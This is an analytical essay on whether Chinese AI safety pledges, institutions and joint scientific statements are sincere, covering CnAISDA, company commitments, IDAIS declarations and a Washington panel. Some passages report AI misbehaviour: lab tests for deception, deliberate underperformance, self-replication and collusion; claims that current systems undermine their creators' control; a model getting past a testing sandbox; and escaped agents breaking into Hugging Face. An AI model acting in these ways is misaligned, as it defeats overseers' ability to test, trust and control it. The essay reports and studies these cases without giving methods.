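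Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and some of China's leading AI experts soon wanted one too. Several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea at BAAI's conference in June 2024. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become China's institute, and websites appeared that claimed to represent one. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" that June, mentioned a national research network in a slide at the United Nations in September, and later led a municipal institute in Beijing. Meanwhile, other countries' institutes had formed an international network without China. CnAISDA appeared in February 2025, on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) interpreted it as a bid for a place in international discussions.

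CnAISDA is a coalition of eight existing institutions: Tsinghua and Peking universities, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and two research bodies linked to the industry ministry. One, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), tests AI models. Singer and colleagues were surprised by the other, the China Center for Information Industry Development, because it has little connection to AI. They suggest it may be there to provide administrative support, or to speak for industrial development among so many advocates of safety. Forming a coalition spared the government from choosing between the competing groups.

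Tsinghua is at the centre of the association, which uses the university's address and telephone number. Four of the five people who sign most often lead the association or speak for it. Its leaders include Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, as well as Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Fu Ying does not appear on its website but has been its main public advocate. She said it was "established with government support", and an official of the state's economic planning agency has publicly confirmed this. Its exact relationship with the government remains unclear.

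The association is weak evidence of sincerity. In mid-2025, CnAISDA seemed to have no staff, research team or budget of its own, and its website existed only in English. The British institute, by contrast, started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff, and it tests models itself. Singer and colleagues concluded that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad. They thought its leaders were genuinely concerned about catastrophic risk, but that the government probably backed it mostly to take part in international discussions.

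The founding document that CnAISDA presented in Paris reads much like an IDAIS statement. It calls for scientific consensus on red lines, for the means to curb dangerous models, and for "early warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks". The Chinese version mentions giving early warning (进行预警) of such systems but has no word for thresholds. This may be loose translation, but it means that the part a regulator could enforce appears only in the version for foreigners.

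Many of China's leading developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the model. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the Beijing red lines with Fu Ying, has warned that publishing the weights of increasingly powerful models could lead to catastrophe. Fu, who champions the association, disagreed with him in her article announcing it. She conceded that such models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their openness makes problems easier to detect. Many researchers share her view, but it also suits Chinese companies, for which caution on this question would be expensive.

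CnAISDA has since become more active, mostly as a host. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, it held the conference's first plenary session on AI safety, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reported. A year later it hosted a closed-door evening there on testing and standards for more than 70 people, including members of British and American delegations. Yao named three main risks from advanced AI: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and the erosion of people's thinking. He also presented his Tsinghua team's work on automated testing. The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) still describes the association as a "collaborative network" and a platform for dialogue.

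Some observers had hoped for a body with power over Chinese developers. The plenum had called for an AI safety supervision system in July 2024, and in April 2025 the official summary of a Politburo study session called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. But in September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was still urging China to quickly create a comprehensive system to control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

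### What the companies promised

The company pledges are a more direct test, because professors cannot hold back a model they do not own. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, developers promised to write safety frameworks with concrete risk thresholds that would trigger protective action. Zhipu AI signed there, and two more Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined on the sidelines of the Paris summit.

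In December 2024, a Chinese industry alliance under the guidance of the industry ministry released safety commitments closely modelled on those from Seoul. The 17 signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. In July 2025, companies renewed the commitments under CnAISDA's name, with slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and on preventing risks from the most advanced models.

DeepSeek, then China's most celebrated developer, did not sign the renewal. Its founder had met Xi Jinping and the premier earlier that year, and it was perhaps the company with the most to lose from a real constraint. It may no longer have wanted to be tied to the promise, or it may only have skipped a ceremony.

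In October 2025, Elmgren, Singer and Guest reported in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was also patchy. But according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the number of companies with safety frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also counts twelve and lists their usual contents, including thresholds, safeguards and promises to pause.

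The Chinese signatories therefore had plenty of examples to copy. A few employees could draft a framework in a few weeks, so a sincere company would almost certainly write one, though it may never have a reason to delay a model. This makes the lack of a framework stronger evidence of insincerity than the lack of a delayed release. 01.AI and MiniMax could say in their defense that they had signed only eight months earlier, but Zhipu had signed seventeen months earlier.

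### What the Shanghai laboratory tested

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory did more in July 2025, when it and Brian Tse's Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of advanced models. The framework divides models into three zones. A model in the green zone is safe enough for routine use with monitoring. One that crosses a "yellow line", an early warning sign, needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend its development or deployment.

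The laboratory then applied the scheme to 18 models. Eight were Chinese, with six from Alibaba and two from DeepSeek. The other ten came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives the results for seven kinds of risk.

| Risk | What the laboratory tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Breaking into servers to find a hidden piece of text; turning a software flaw into a working attack | All green |
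| Biological and chemical weapons | Finding errors in laboratory procedures; knowledge of hazardous substances and refusal to share it | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models through dialogue | Most yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberately doing badly in tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
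| Uncontrolled AI research | Secretly pursuing a different goal from the assigned one during AI development | All green |
| Self-replication | Installing a complete working copy of itself on other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several AI agents cooperating in fraud | No zone assigned |

No model crossed a red line. The laboratory did not assign collusion to a zone because the risk depends on interactions among many systems and cannot be judged from a single model's abilities. It also found that newer models were gradually becoming less safe on cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion.

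The tests cover four of the five Beijing red lines, leaving only power seeking without its own test. So Zhou Bowen's laboratory was measuring much of what his fellow scientists had said no system should be able to do. The laboratory used testing software from the British institute, and Jack Clark of Anthropic saw its findings as converging with British and American work. Running this many tests on 18 models takes a real commitment of staff and computing power, though a modest one for a large state laboratory whose job includes safety research.

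The laboratory risked less with this evaluation than it might have, since it tested none of its own models. The evaluation also left out Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax, the three Chinese companies that had by then signed the Seoul commitments, so it did not show whether their products were near the lines.

The scheme's deeper problem is that it calls for controlled deployment after a yellow result, but the weights of 13 of the 18 models, including all eight Chinese ones, were already public. It was too late to control the deployment of those models, and the laboratory had no power to impose controls on Alibaba or DeepSeek anyway.

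Elmgren and colleagues called the work a significant step forward. In AI Frontiers they added that Chinese safety work was still far less mature than American work, technically and in policy, and that relative progress was not evidence of "a high absolute level of concern or action". In their June paper they had called CnAISDA's creation a significant victory for experts who had long warned about catastrophe. By October they judged that CnAISDA, like the wider Chinese AI world, had "taken little substantive action" on risks of global scale. Both judgments can be true, since the first is about the experts' influence and the second is about what China had done with their advice.

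### How outside assessors compare Chinese and Western developers

Later assessments mostly put Chinese companies behind the best Western ones. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 AI agents, five of them from companies incorporated in China. Only one of those five had a published safety framework, compared with 14 of the other 25 (56%). With so few Chinese agents, the gap could be due to chance. If each had a 56% chance of having a published framework, at most one of the five would have one about 12% of the time. The researchers also caution that Chinese companies may comply with standards without documenting it publicly.

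The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, grades individual companies. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and Elon Musk's xAI had disclosed more about how they assess risks, joining Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. On disclosure, then, Z.ai was closer to the American leaders than the Seoul record suggests. The index also found that the companies' evaluations were still narrow in scope and that outside reviews were far from independent. Some American companies' frameworks had serious gaps. Meta's set the trigger for safeguards too high, and xAI's didn't specify what would happen after a breach.

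Concordia AI runs a monitor that scores models for risk over time. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had stayed consistently low-risk. The risk scores of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose sharply at first and then fell, which would fit Chinese developers adding safeguards later than their American rivals. In May 2026, Concordia reported that protections against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it announced in its newsletter, also called *AI Safety in China*, that the risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia co-writes guidance with some of the organisations whose models it might rate, so it is not fully independent. But it is unlikely to be trying to flatter Chinese companies, since GPT and Claude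 look safest in its ranking.

State bodies have published unflattering results too. A major state-affiliated think tank, probably CAICT, found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. In a separate report, it acknowledged that humans might lose control of AGI, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon. If the think tank was CAICT, a founding member of CnAISDA takes the risk much less seriously than Yao does. CAICT began its 2026 safety assessments by inviting companies to register, as *ChinAI #351* describes, so a company that expects to do badly can presumably stay away.

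Zeng has kept working on the problem. In February 2026, his Beijing institute released a set of tests for advanced risks, presented in *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), on which Zeng is the last author. But he has used milder language in work with companies than he did at the Security Council. In November 2026, he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led a report for the World Internet Conference, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, to which staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent contributed. The report puts misuse, false information and failures of critical systems first, and calls catastrophic risks "insufficiently understood". It does recommend testing models for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance and keeping the option of shutdown where harm could be widespread and irreversible. The companies did not promise to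 do any of this, and the report states that it does not speak for its contributors.

### The model that Z.ai held back

The clearest example of a Chinese signatory giving something up for safety came in 2026, when Z.ai released its model GLM-5.3 in stages, citing the danger that people could use it for harm as well as good. Selected security partners first tested the model under controlled conditions. The company then widened access, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations and preparations. This account comes from *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote together, so it is partly the company's description of itself. Concordia's newsletter had reported the staged release in September.

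By the standard set out above, this delay counts for more than any number of pledges. Competitors publish quickly, so waiting gives them time to catch up. A delay of a few days would do Z.ai little harm, but several months could lose it a lead. Z.ai might also have wanted to please regulators, who had grown more worried about dangerous capabilities after the summer's accidents. The company did eventually publish the weights, so the episode shows that it was willing to wait, but not whether it would give up a release altogether.

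The joint framework also partly fixes the weakness in the Shanghai laboratory's scheme. Tse and colleagues recognise that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights, and that a little further training can remove the model's safeguards. They therefore want open models to count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than closed ones. They also want developers to test what a skilled attacker could make the model do after modifying it, release borderline models only in stages, and suspend the release of any model that crosses a red line.

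This is close to what Zhipu promised at Seoul, but the document is only advice to developers in general. To keep its promise, Z.ai would have to adopt thresholds as its own policy and commit to acting when a model reaches them. The advice also relies on an overall judgment of four factors, one of which is how well society could cope with the harm, so a company eager to release a model could persuade itself that the risk was acceptable. The framework adopts red lines for loss of control but leaves it out of the list of risks that open release makes worse, because the drafters found no substantial evidence that publishing weights adds to it.

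Other companies took smaller steps in the autumn. In October, Concordia's newsletter reported that ByteDance had set up a new safety department and that Kimi's developer was curbing its model's use for cyberattacks. Kimi K3 had got past a British testing sandbox in August, so its developer had an obvious reason to act that was unrelated to scientists' statements.

### What the Entity List does to the test

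A Chinese laboratory could show good faith through demanding steps that need a foreign partner, such as letting American experts test its models or running joint experiments on how to verify an agreement. In March 2025, the US government made such cooperation harder by putting BAAI on the Entity List, which bars organisations under American jurisdiction from trading with a listed body or transferring technology to it. Washington generally justifies such listings by citing ties to foreign military activity.

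BAAI was the local partner for the Beijing meeting and belongs to CnAISDA. The listing does not forbid conversation, but as Elmgren and colleagues point out, nobody can be quite sure where conversation ends and technology transfer begins in AI, and this uncertainty is bound to discourage people. An American researcher wanting to compare methods for detecting deception with BAAI would be wise to consult a lawyer first.

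American sanctions also affect ordinary academic exchange. In March 2026, a leading AI conference cited a US sanctions list when it barred some Chinese scholars from submitting papers, and several Chinese scientific organisations announced boycotts, according to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance*. CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance* identifies the conference as NeurIPS. After the boycotts, a Chinese scientist who works with Americans may have to justify doing so at home. That would make cooperation harder than it was in 2023, and therefore better evidence that the scientist's warnings are sincere.

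American officials have reasons for caution. Safety tests reveal a good deal about what a model can do, and the industrial development centre in CnAISDA also works for China's military industry. But they cannot fairly treat the absence of joint testing with BAAI as a sign of Chinese insincerity while US rules discourage Americans from taking part. Other countries can more easily find out whether BAAI would open its work to foreign testers. Singapore has already worked with it on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and the British institute has approached Chinese organisations.

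## The statements of 2025 and 2026, and the repetition of names

American sanctions made joint experiments harder, but Chinese and American scientists kept signing joint statements. Four appeared between July 2025 and April 2026. Two came out of IDAIS meetings in Shanghai and London, and the other two came from public campaigns and had far more signatories.

### Shanghai and the models that deceive

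In June 2025, according to MIRI, Andrew Yao warned that once AI models are intelligent enough "they will deceive people" and called for attention to "existential risks". Deception was also the main subject of the fourth IDAIS meeting, held in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July. The Safe AI Forum organised it with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean.

In Beijing the signatories had treated deception as something a future system might do, but in Shanghai they wrote that some of today's systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and they described examples. Capability means that a model can mislead its testers, and propensity means that it tends to, which is more worrying. Concordia AI, whose chief executive Brian Tse signed the text, thought this showed a greater sense of urgency than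 before but found much of the rest familiar.

The signatories wanted developers to test their most advanced models rigorously and monitor them before and after release. They asked governments for "global verifiable red lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. They also wanted research on systems that are safe by design, so that developers would not have to add safeguards afterwards. IDAIS describes the new red lines as limits on what an AI may do, whereas several of the Beijing lines were limits on what it is able to do. Regulators can check behaviour more easily than a hidden ability, but a model that behaves well only when it is being watched, the problem the signatories had met to discuss, would pass the check.

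Afterwards they presented the text to senior Chinese officials and technology executives, much as they had in Beijing. That month Yao also accompanied Geoffrey Hinton to a meeting with Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo. Concordia AI notes that the official summary does not record which risks they discussed. The meeting confirms that Yao has access to the leadership but does not show whether he has persuaded it of anything.

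Yao sounded milder a few days later, when he spoke to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai at the World AI Conference. *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025) reported him as saying that artificial general intelligence was arriving faster than expected. But he attributed the fear of losing control of it to "several experts", and said that people everywhere could live better lives if safety governance was done well. He also praised Shanghai as a place to work on safety governance.

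But Yao gave his own reason for concern. He said that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design. A programmer can prove that a sorting algorithm will put any list in order, including lists that nobody has tried. No comparable proof exists for a large AI model, so its developers have to infer from tests how it will behave in untested situations. Yao won his Turing Award for work on the theory of computation, and he was applying the standards of that field.

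### A deadline, then a prohibition

In September 2025 the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations General Assembly. The call urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan signed it, according to the list published with the French version, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*.

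The signatories did not say where the lines should be. The organisers give examples, including self-replicating systems, AI control of nuclear weapons, social scoring and mass surveillance, but explain that the campaign does not focus on endorsing any particular one. The last two could embarrass the Chinese government, but Yao and the others did not have to take a position on them because the examples are not part of the text. Their signatures are therefore weaker evidence about specific limits than those from Beijing. The campaign did add a deadline, which would make it clear if governments failed to act in time.

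At least four organisations from mainland China also signed in their own names: BAAI, Zeng's Beijing institute, the Shanghai AI Research Institute and the model developer Z.ai. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed as an individual, but neither OpenAI nor any other leading American developer signed. An organisation's signature ought to count for more than an employee's, but Z.ai risked little, because it agreed that governments should set limits when it did not know which of its models, if any, those limits would affect.

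The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, goes much further. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be built "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. A red line rules out a particular ability and leaves developers free to improve everything else, whereas this ban would stop them from building a whole class of system, which some American companies have openly set as their goal.

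Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reports that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the statement. The organisers named Yao and Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, as signatories in the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. Zeng has said that he and Xue Lan were among those behind the statement.

Zhang Peng of Z.ai was the only chief executive to sign the statement among the eight developers compared in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025). Fifteen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, none of them from the companies' leadership. Nobody from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud had signed.

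It is less clear what he thought he was giving up. Three weeks earlier he had told reporters that superintelligence was too vague to tie to a date, and that any version available by 2030 would probably surpass humans only in some respects (Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030?* (2025)). An executive who does not expect full superintelligence this decade can support a ban without changing his plans for the next few models. His signature is still better evidence than silence, because it would make announcing a superintelligence project later awkward for him.

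At a discussion in Washington in April 2026, Zeng explained what he had meant by signing. He said there was as yet no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept from causing catastrophe, and no practical way to do it. But he added, "I'm not saying we shouldn't have powerful AI", according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. He hoped for a "super altruistic" superintelligence that would care about weaker beings, and doubted that anyone could ever prove an AI completely safe. If he is right, scientists could lift the ban only by agreeing on how much risk is acceptable, and the statement gives no figure for that.

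The idea of a ban also reached readers in China. In February 2026 a commentator for the People's Daily interviewed Zeng about the open letter, and China Daily published an English version, *Superintelligence development* (2026), whose headline continued "Better slow than sorry". The interview was not an endorsement, but editors at a Party newspaper would hardly have given Zeng the space if the leadership had considered the subject forbidden.

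Of all the texts, this one comes closest to addressing the race argument, because the signatories ask for a limit on development itself. But it is too short to cover what a country should do if others refuse to stop, so a Chinese scientist could sign it sincerely and still believe that China should keep building until everyone agrees to a ban.

### London and the threat from attackers

The fifth IDAIS meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin as signatories, along with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The declaration was chiefly about the danger of people misusing AI. The signatories asked states to recognise "the common threat" from the spread of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, and to commit to preventing them. They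 thought the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

The signatories predicted that within a year, criminals and other non-state actors with very few resources would gain some hacking abilities that only states had possessed, and they thought some damage was already likely. The risk from biology was developing more slowly. But AI systems were beating experts with doctorates on tasks relevant to designing pathogens, and the signatories feared that many more people might soon be able to attempt mass-casualty attacks.

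Their remedies were more practical than those in the earlier texts:

- Governments and developers should set thresholds for hacking ability. A model above a threshold would have to undergo testing before release, and its release could be delayed. A "legal compact" should establish this, since voluntary promises would not be enough.
- Developers should give trusted defenders early access to such models, so that they can repair weaknesses before attackers find them.
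- Companies that synthesise DNA should have to screen orders for dangerous sequences.
- Developers who publish their models' weights should remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, because safeguards added later are easy to bypass.

*Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), published by Zhang Ya-Qin's institute, Tsinghua AIR, includes the full text in both languages. The stakes are "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in the English version, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese. The difference looks like a translator's mistake, and the Chinese text is no less alarming about deaths.

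The London declaration mentions loss of control only near the end. It presents this as one of the later risks, and the problems with cyberattacks as a warning of them. Someone who thinks AI will never escape human control could therefore agree with nearly all of the declaration, since the threat from criminals is reason enough to want better protection for hospitals and power grids.

Such a skeptic would find the other texts harder to sign. He could sign the Global Call if he took its red lines to be about weapons or children's safety, but he would have to overlook its warning about human control. He might support the prohibition on superintelligence for the sake of jobs or civil liberties, both of which it mentions. The Shanghai statement would be the hardest for him to accept, because its main claim is that AI systems already undermine their makers' control. It is therefore the best evidence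 of the four that its signatories fear loss of control in particular.

Each IDAIS meeting had its own theme, and different organisers ran the public campaigns, so the London meeting does not show that the scientists had stopped worrying about AI catastrophe. The distinction between themes soon blurred, because the intruders who broke into Hugging Face that July were OpenAI's own escaped AI agents.

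The new emphasis makes the race argument less of an obstacle. Each government can want to keep dangerous tools from terrorists, and can set up its own testing, without trusting the other. The signatories in Beijing, by contrast, had wanted international audits of national rules. But the London measures would also do less to end a race. They delay a model's release, not its training, so a country could adopt all of them and still build more powerful systems as fast as before.

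The signatories of the London declaration wrote that delays were particularly important for models with open weights. Such delays would hold China back, because its developers rely on open release more than most American ones do. The demand is therefore hard to reconcile with the idea that the declaration was meant to slow America down and leave China alone.

### The same names each time

Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed all four statements, as well as the three earlier IDAIS texts. Skeptics can fairly object that the many Chinese warnings may come from only a few people. The organisers sometimes encourage readers to count texts rather than people. The Global Call's campaign page cites the Beijing red lines as an example of scientific consensus, although all four of the Chinese scientists named above had signed those too. Charbel Raphaël (2025), in *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel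 Laureates*, advertised the campaign's "top signatories" from the 2023 extinction statement, including Zhang Ya-Qin. The repeated names reassured his readers that respected people were still worried, but did not show that more people shared the concern.

The table shows everyone from mainland China who signed at least two of the first four IDAIS statements.

| | Ditchley Park, 2023 | Beijing, 2024 | Venice, 2024 | Shanghai, 2025 |
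|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao (Tsinghua) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang Ya-Qin (Tsinghua) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zeng Yi (Chinese Academy of Sciences) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| HongJiang Zhang (BAAI) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Xue Lan (Tsinghua) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fu Ying (former diplomat) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yang Yaodong (Peking University) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wang Zhongyuan (BAAI) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
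| Tian Tian (RealAI) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| He Tianxing (Tsinghua) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lu Chaochao (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Another 14 people signed once, which brings the total to 25 individuals and 44 signatures. IDAIS lists 15 signatories from mainland China for the Shanghai statement alone, eight of whom had not signed an IDAIS statement before. The Western names repeat even more, with Bengio, Russell, Gillian Hadfield, Adam Gleave and Fynn Heide on all four lists. Organisers naturally invite people back, especially those who, like Yao and Zhang, helped to start the series.

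Three of BAAI's leaders signed in Beijing and two in Venice, but nobody from BAAI signed in Shanghai. The US government had put BAAI on the Entity List four months earlier, which may have made its staff or the organisers more careful. Or the Shanghai hosts may simply have invited people they knew.

The leaders of the largest Chinese developers are not on any of the four lists. Senior people from Zhipu AI and ByteDance signed in 2024, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the model developer Stepfun, signed in Shanghai, but no one from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, MiniMax or Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi, has signed. These absences matter more than the repeated names because limits on AI would apply to those companies.

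### Why five statements are worth less than five witnesses

Take again the official who puts the probability that China would accept limits at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose, generously, that each of the five IDAIS statements is twice as likely to appear if China would accept limits as if it would not. If the statements were independent, the odds would double five times:

1/4 × 2⁵ = 8, or odds of 8 to 1

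That is a probability of about 89%. If instead the same people signed every time and the later statements added nothing, the official should count only the first statement. The odds would then be 1 to 2, or 33%.

The later statements are some evidence that the signers were sincere, because people could have quietly stopped signing. Between 2023 and 2026, relations with Washington remained poor and Chinese scientists remained under pressure to help their country catch up. Yao still kept accepting invitations, which makes it less likely that he first signed as a courtesy to a friend. The texts also changed, and someone willing to sign a call for more safety research may refuse to sign a call for a ban. Each meeting after the first also brought in some new people.

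If the first statement doubles the odds and each of the other four multiplies them by 1.2, the official's estimate ends at about 51%. The 1.2 is a guess, but any sensible figure for the later statements is well below 2.

Even 51% is probably too high for this claim. Repeated signatures are mainly evidence of whether the signatories mean what they sign, and that can change the official's estimate only so much. Suppose the official thinks the probability that China would accept limits is 25% if the signatories are sincere and 15% if they are not, and considers the two cases equally likely. This gives the earlier estimate of 20%. A hundred more signatures might make the official certain that Yao is sincere, but they could not raise the estimate above 25%. There is no such ceiling on the official's confidence that some leading Chinese scientists are worried, and the repetition helps to settle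 that question.

Two of the new signatories in Shanghai, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, work at CAICT, the testing body linked to the industry ministry. Their signatures do not commit the ministry, but they can provide information that Yao's cannot, because both are much closer to the daily work of regulation than a university dean.

Zheng Nanning, who signed none of the statements, may have provided even better evidence. A former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, he briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, as Gao Wen had done years before. According to Concordia AI, he had not previously spoken in public about the safety of the most advanced AI. In July he told the World AI Conference that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond what humans can predict or control. He also said that rapid deployment might give a company or country a temporary advantage but would probably weaken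 human oversight. If his speech was independent of the IDAIS statements and doubled the odds, it would raise an official's estimate from 33% to 50%. Another signature from Yao, which would multiply the odds by 1.2, would raise it only to about 38%.

Zheng was not fully independent, since he moves in the same circles as the signatories and may have picked up the idea from them. Safety also took up just one slide of his talk. But he had no record of saying such things, and no Western organisation had asked him to sign a text.

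A signature from the founder of DeepSeek would be even more informative, because he runs a leading company and has so far not appeared on the lists. His absence is harder to interpret, since the organisers do not publish the names of people they invited or of those who declined. Zhou Bowen attended the Shanghai meeting, which his laboratory helped to host, and two of his researchers are listed as signatories, but he is not. Given his public record, it would be rash to infer that he disagreed.

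## A policy memo and a Senate panel in Washington, April 2026

In April 2026, the month of the London meeting, Americans who wanted stricter limits on AI brought Chinese views into the debate in Washington. MIRI, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a short memo of quotations. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont invited Zeng Yi and Xue Lan to speak by video at a public discussion in the Capitol. Critics fiercely attacked the discussion, mostly over the two men's ties to the Chinese state and hardly ever over what they said.

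### Thirteen promising signals

In the memo, MIRI claims that Beijing has repeatedly shown, since 2017 or earlier, that it is willing to work with other countries on governing AI. The rest of the memo is a list of statements by Chinese officials and other prominent figures, with almost no further argument. MIRI revised the list in July and October.

| Main source of the item | April | July | October |
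|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese officials | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Official documents | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Scientists and scholars | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Press reports | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 | 13 |

The official documents include the Bletchley declaration, which China signed with other countries. The scientists' items include one on CnAISDA, the Chinese safety association, because that item deals mainly with the views of Yao and the association's other leaders.

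The officials are more senior than anyone who has signed an IDAIS statement. Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. In 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, wanted humanity to keep the ability "to press the stop button at critical moments". In July MIRI put a new speech by Xi Jinping at the top of the list. In the speech, Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control".

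Relying on officials makes sense because only the state can agree to limits. But most of the officials in the memo call for rules or a global framework in general terms, and none offers to cap what Chinese companies build. The firmest commitment is Xi's agreement with President Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. This limit is specific, but it covers only one use of AI and does not slow the development of more powerful models. The list therefore supports MIRI's opening claim about willingness to engage fairly well, but it is much weaker evidence that Beijing would agree to the halt MIRI wants.

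The revisions mostly improved the memo. In April MIRI had quoted The Economist, which interpreted an ambiguous clause from the 2024 plenum as Xi's "clearest signal yet that he takes the doomers' concerns seriously". MIRI dropped this interpretation in the version that added Xi's own words. In July it introduced the speech by writing that Xi had "warned that AI could escape human control". By October it had removed this description and quoted the speech without comment. It had also added TC260's third safety framework and corrected the founding date of CnAISDA.

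MIRI still misquotes Xue in one place, where it has him telling Sanders's audience that there were many regional and bilateral "agreements" on AI. Pekingnology's transcript and his own institute's written version both have "initiatives". An agreement commits the parties to something, whereas an initiative may be only a series of meetings, so the misquotation makes existing cooperation sound more solid than Xue thought it was.

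No version of the memo cites an IDAIS statement. MIRI also leaves out the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which several Chinese scientists signed and which calls for something close to MIRI's own goal. The only scientists' statements the memo mentions are the pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023, both as texts that Zeng signed. Zeng appears in three of the 11 items in the April version and four of the 13 in the October version, while Zhang Ya-Qin, who signed every IDAIS statement, does not appear. A reader could easily conclude that the worry among Chinese scientists was mostly Zeng's.

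MIRI may have had a good reason for this choice, since a congressional aide who suspects that Western non-profits arranged the joint statements can't say the same of a vice premier's remarks at Davos. But MIRI also omits contrary evidence. It quotes TC260's warning about self-improving AI but not the passage in the same framework that makes promoting innovation the first priority. Readers wouldn't expect a list of promising signals to be balanced, but an official deciding whether China would keep an agreement needs to see both passages.

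### What Zeng and Xue said

Sanders held his discussion on the evening of 29 April. It lasted about 75 minutes and, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*, was "largely attended by Hill staffers and progressive activists". Zeng and Xue joined from China, where it was seven the next morning. The other two speakers were Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who founded the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who initiated the 2023 extinction statement.

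Sanders began by asking whether Geoffrey Hinton was exaggerating when he put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, and whether Yao was exaggerating about "existential risks". Zeng agreed with both scientists. He added that catastrophe did not require superintelligence, because people already misunderstood current AI so badly that they could not tell when or how it would hurt them. He said they could lose control if they handed decisions to AI and then failed to notice when they needed to step in. They are more likely to miss that moment when AI processes information faster than humans can follow.

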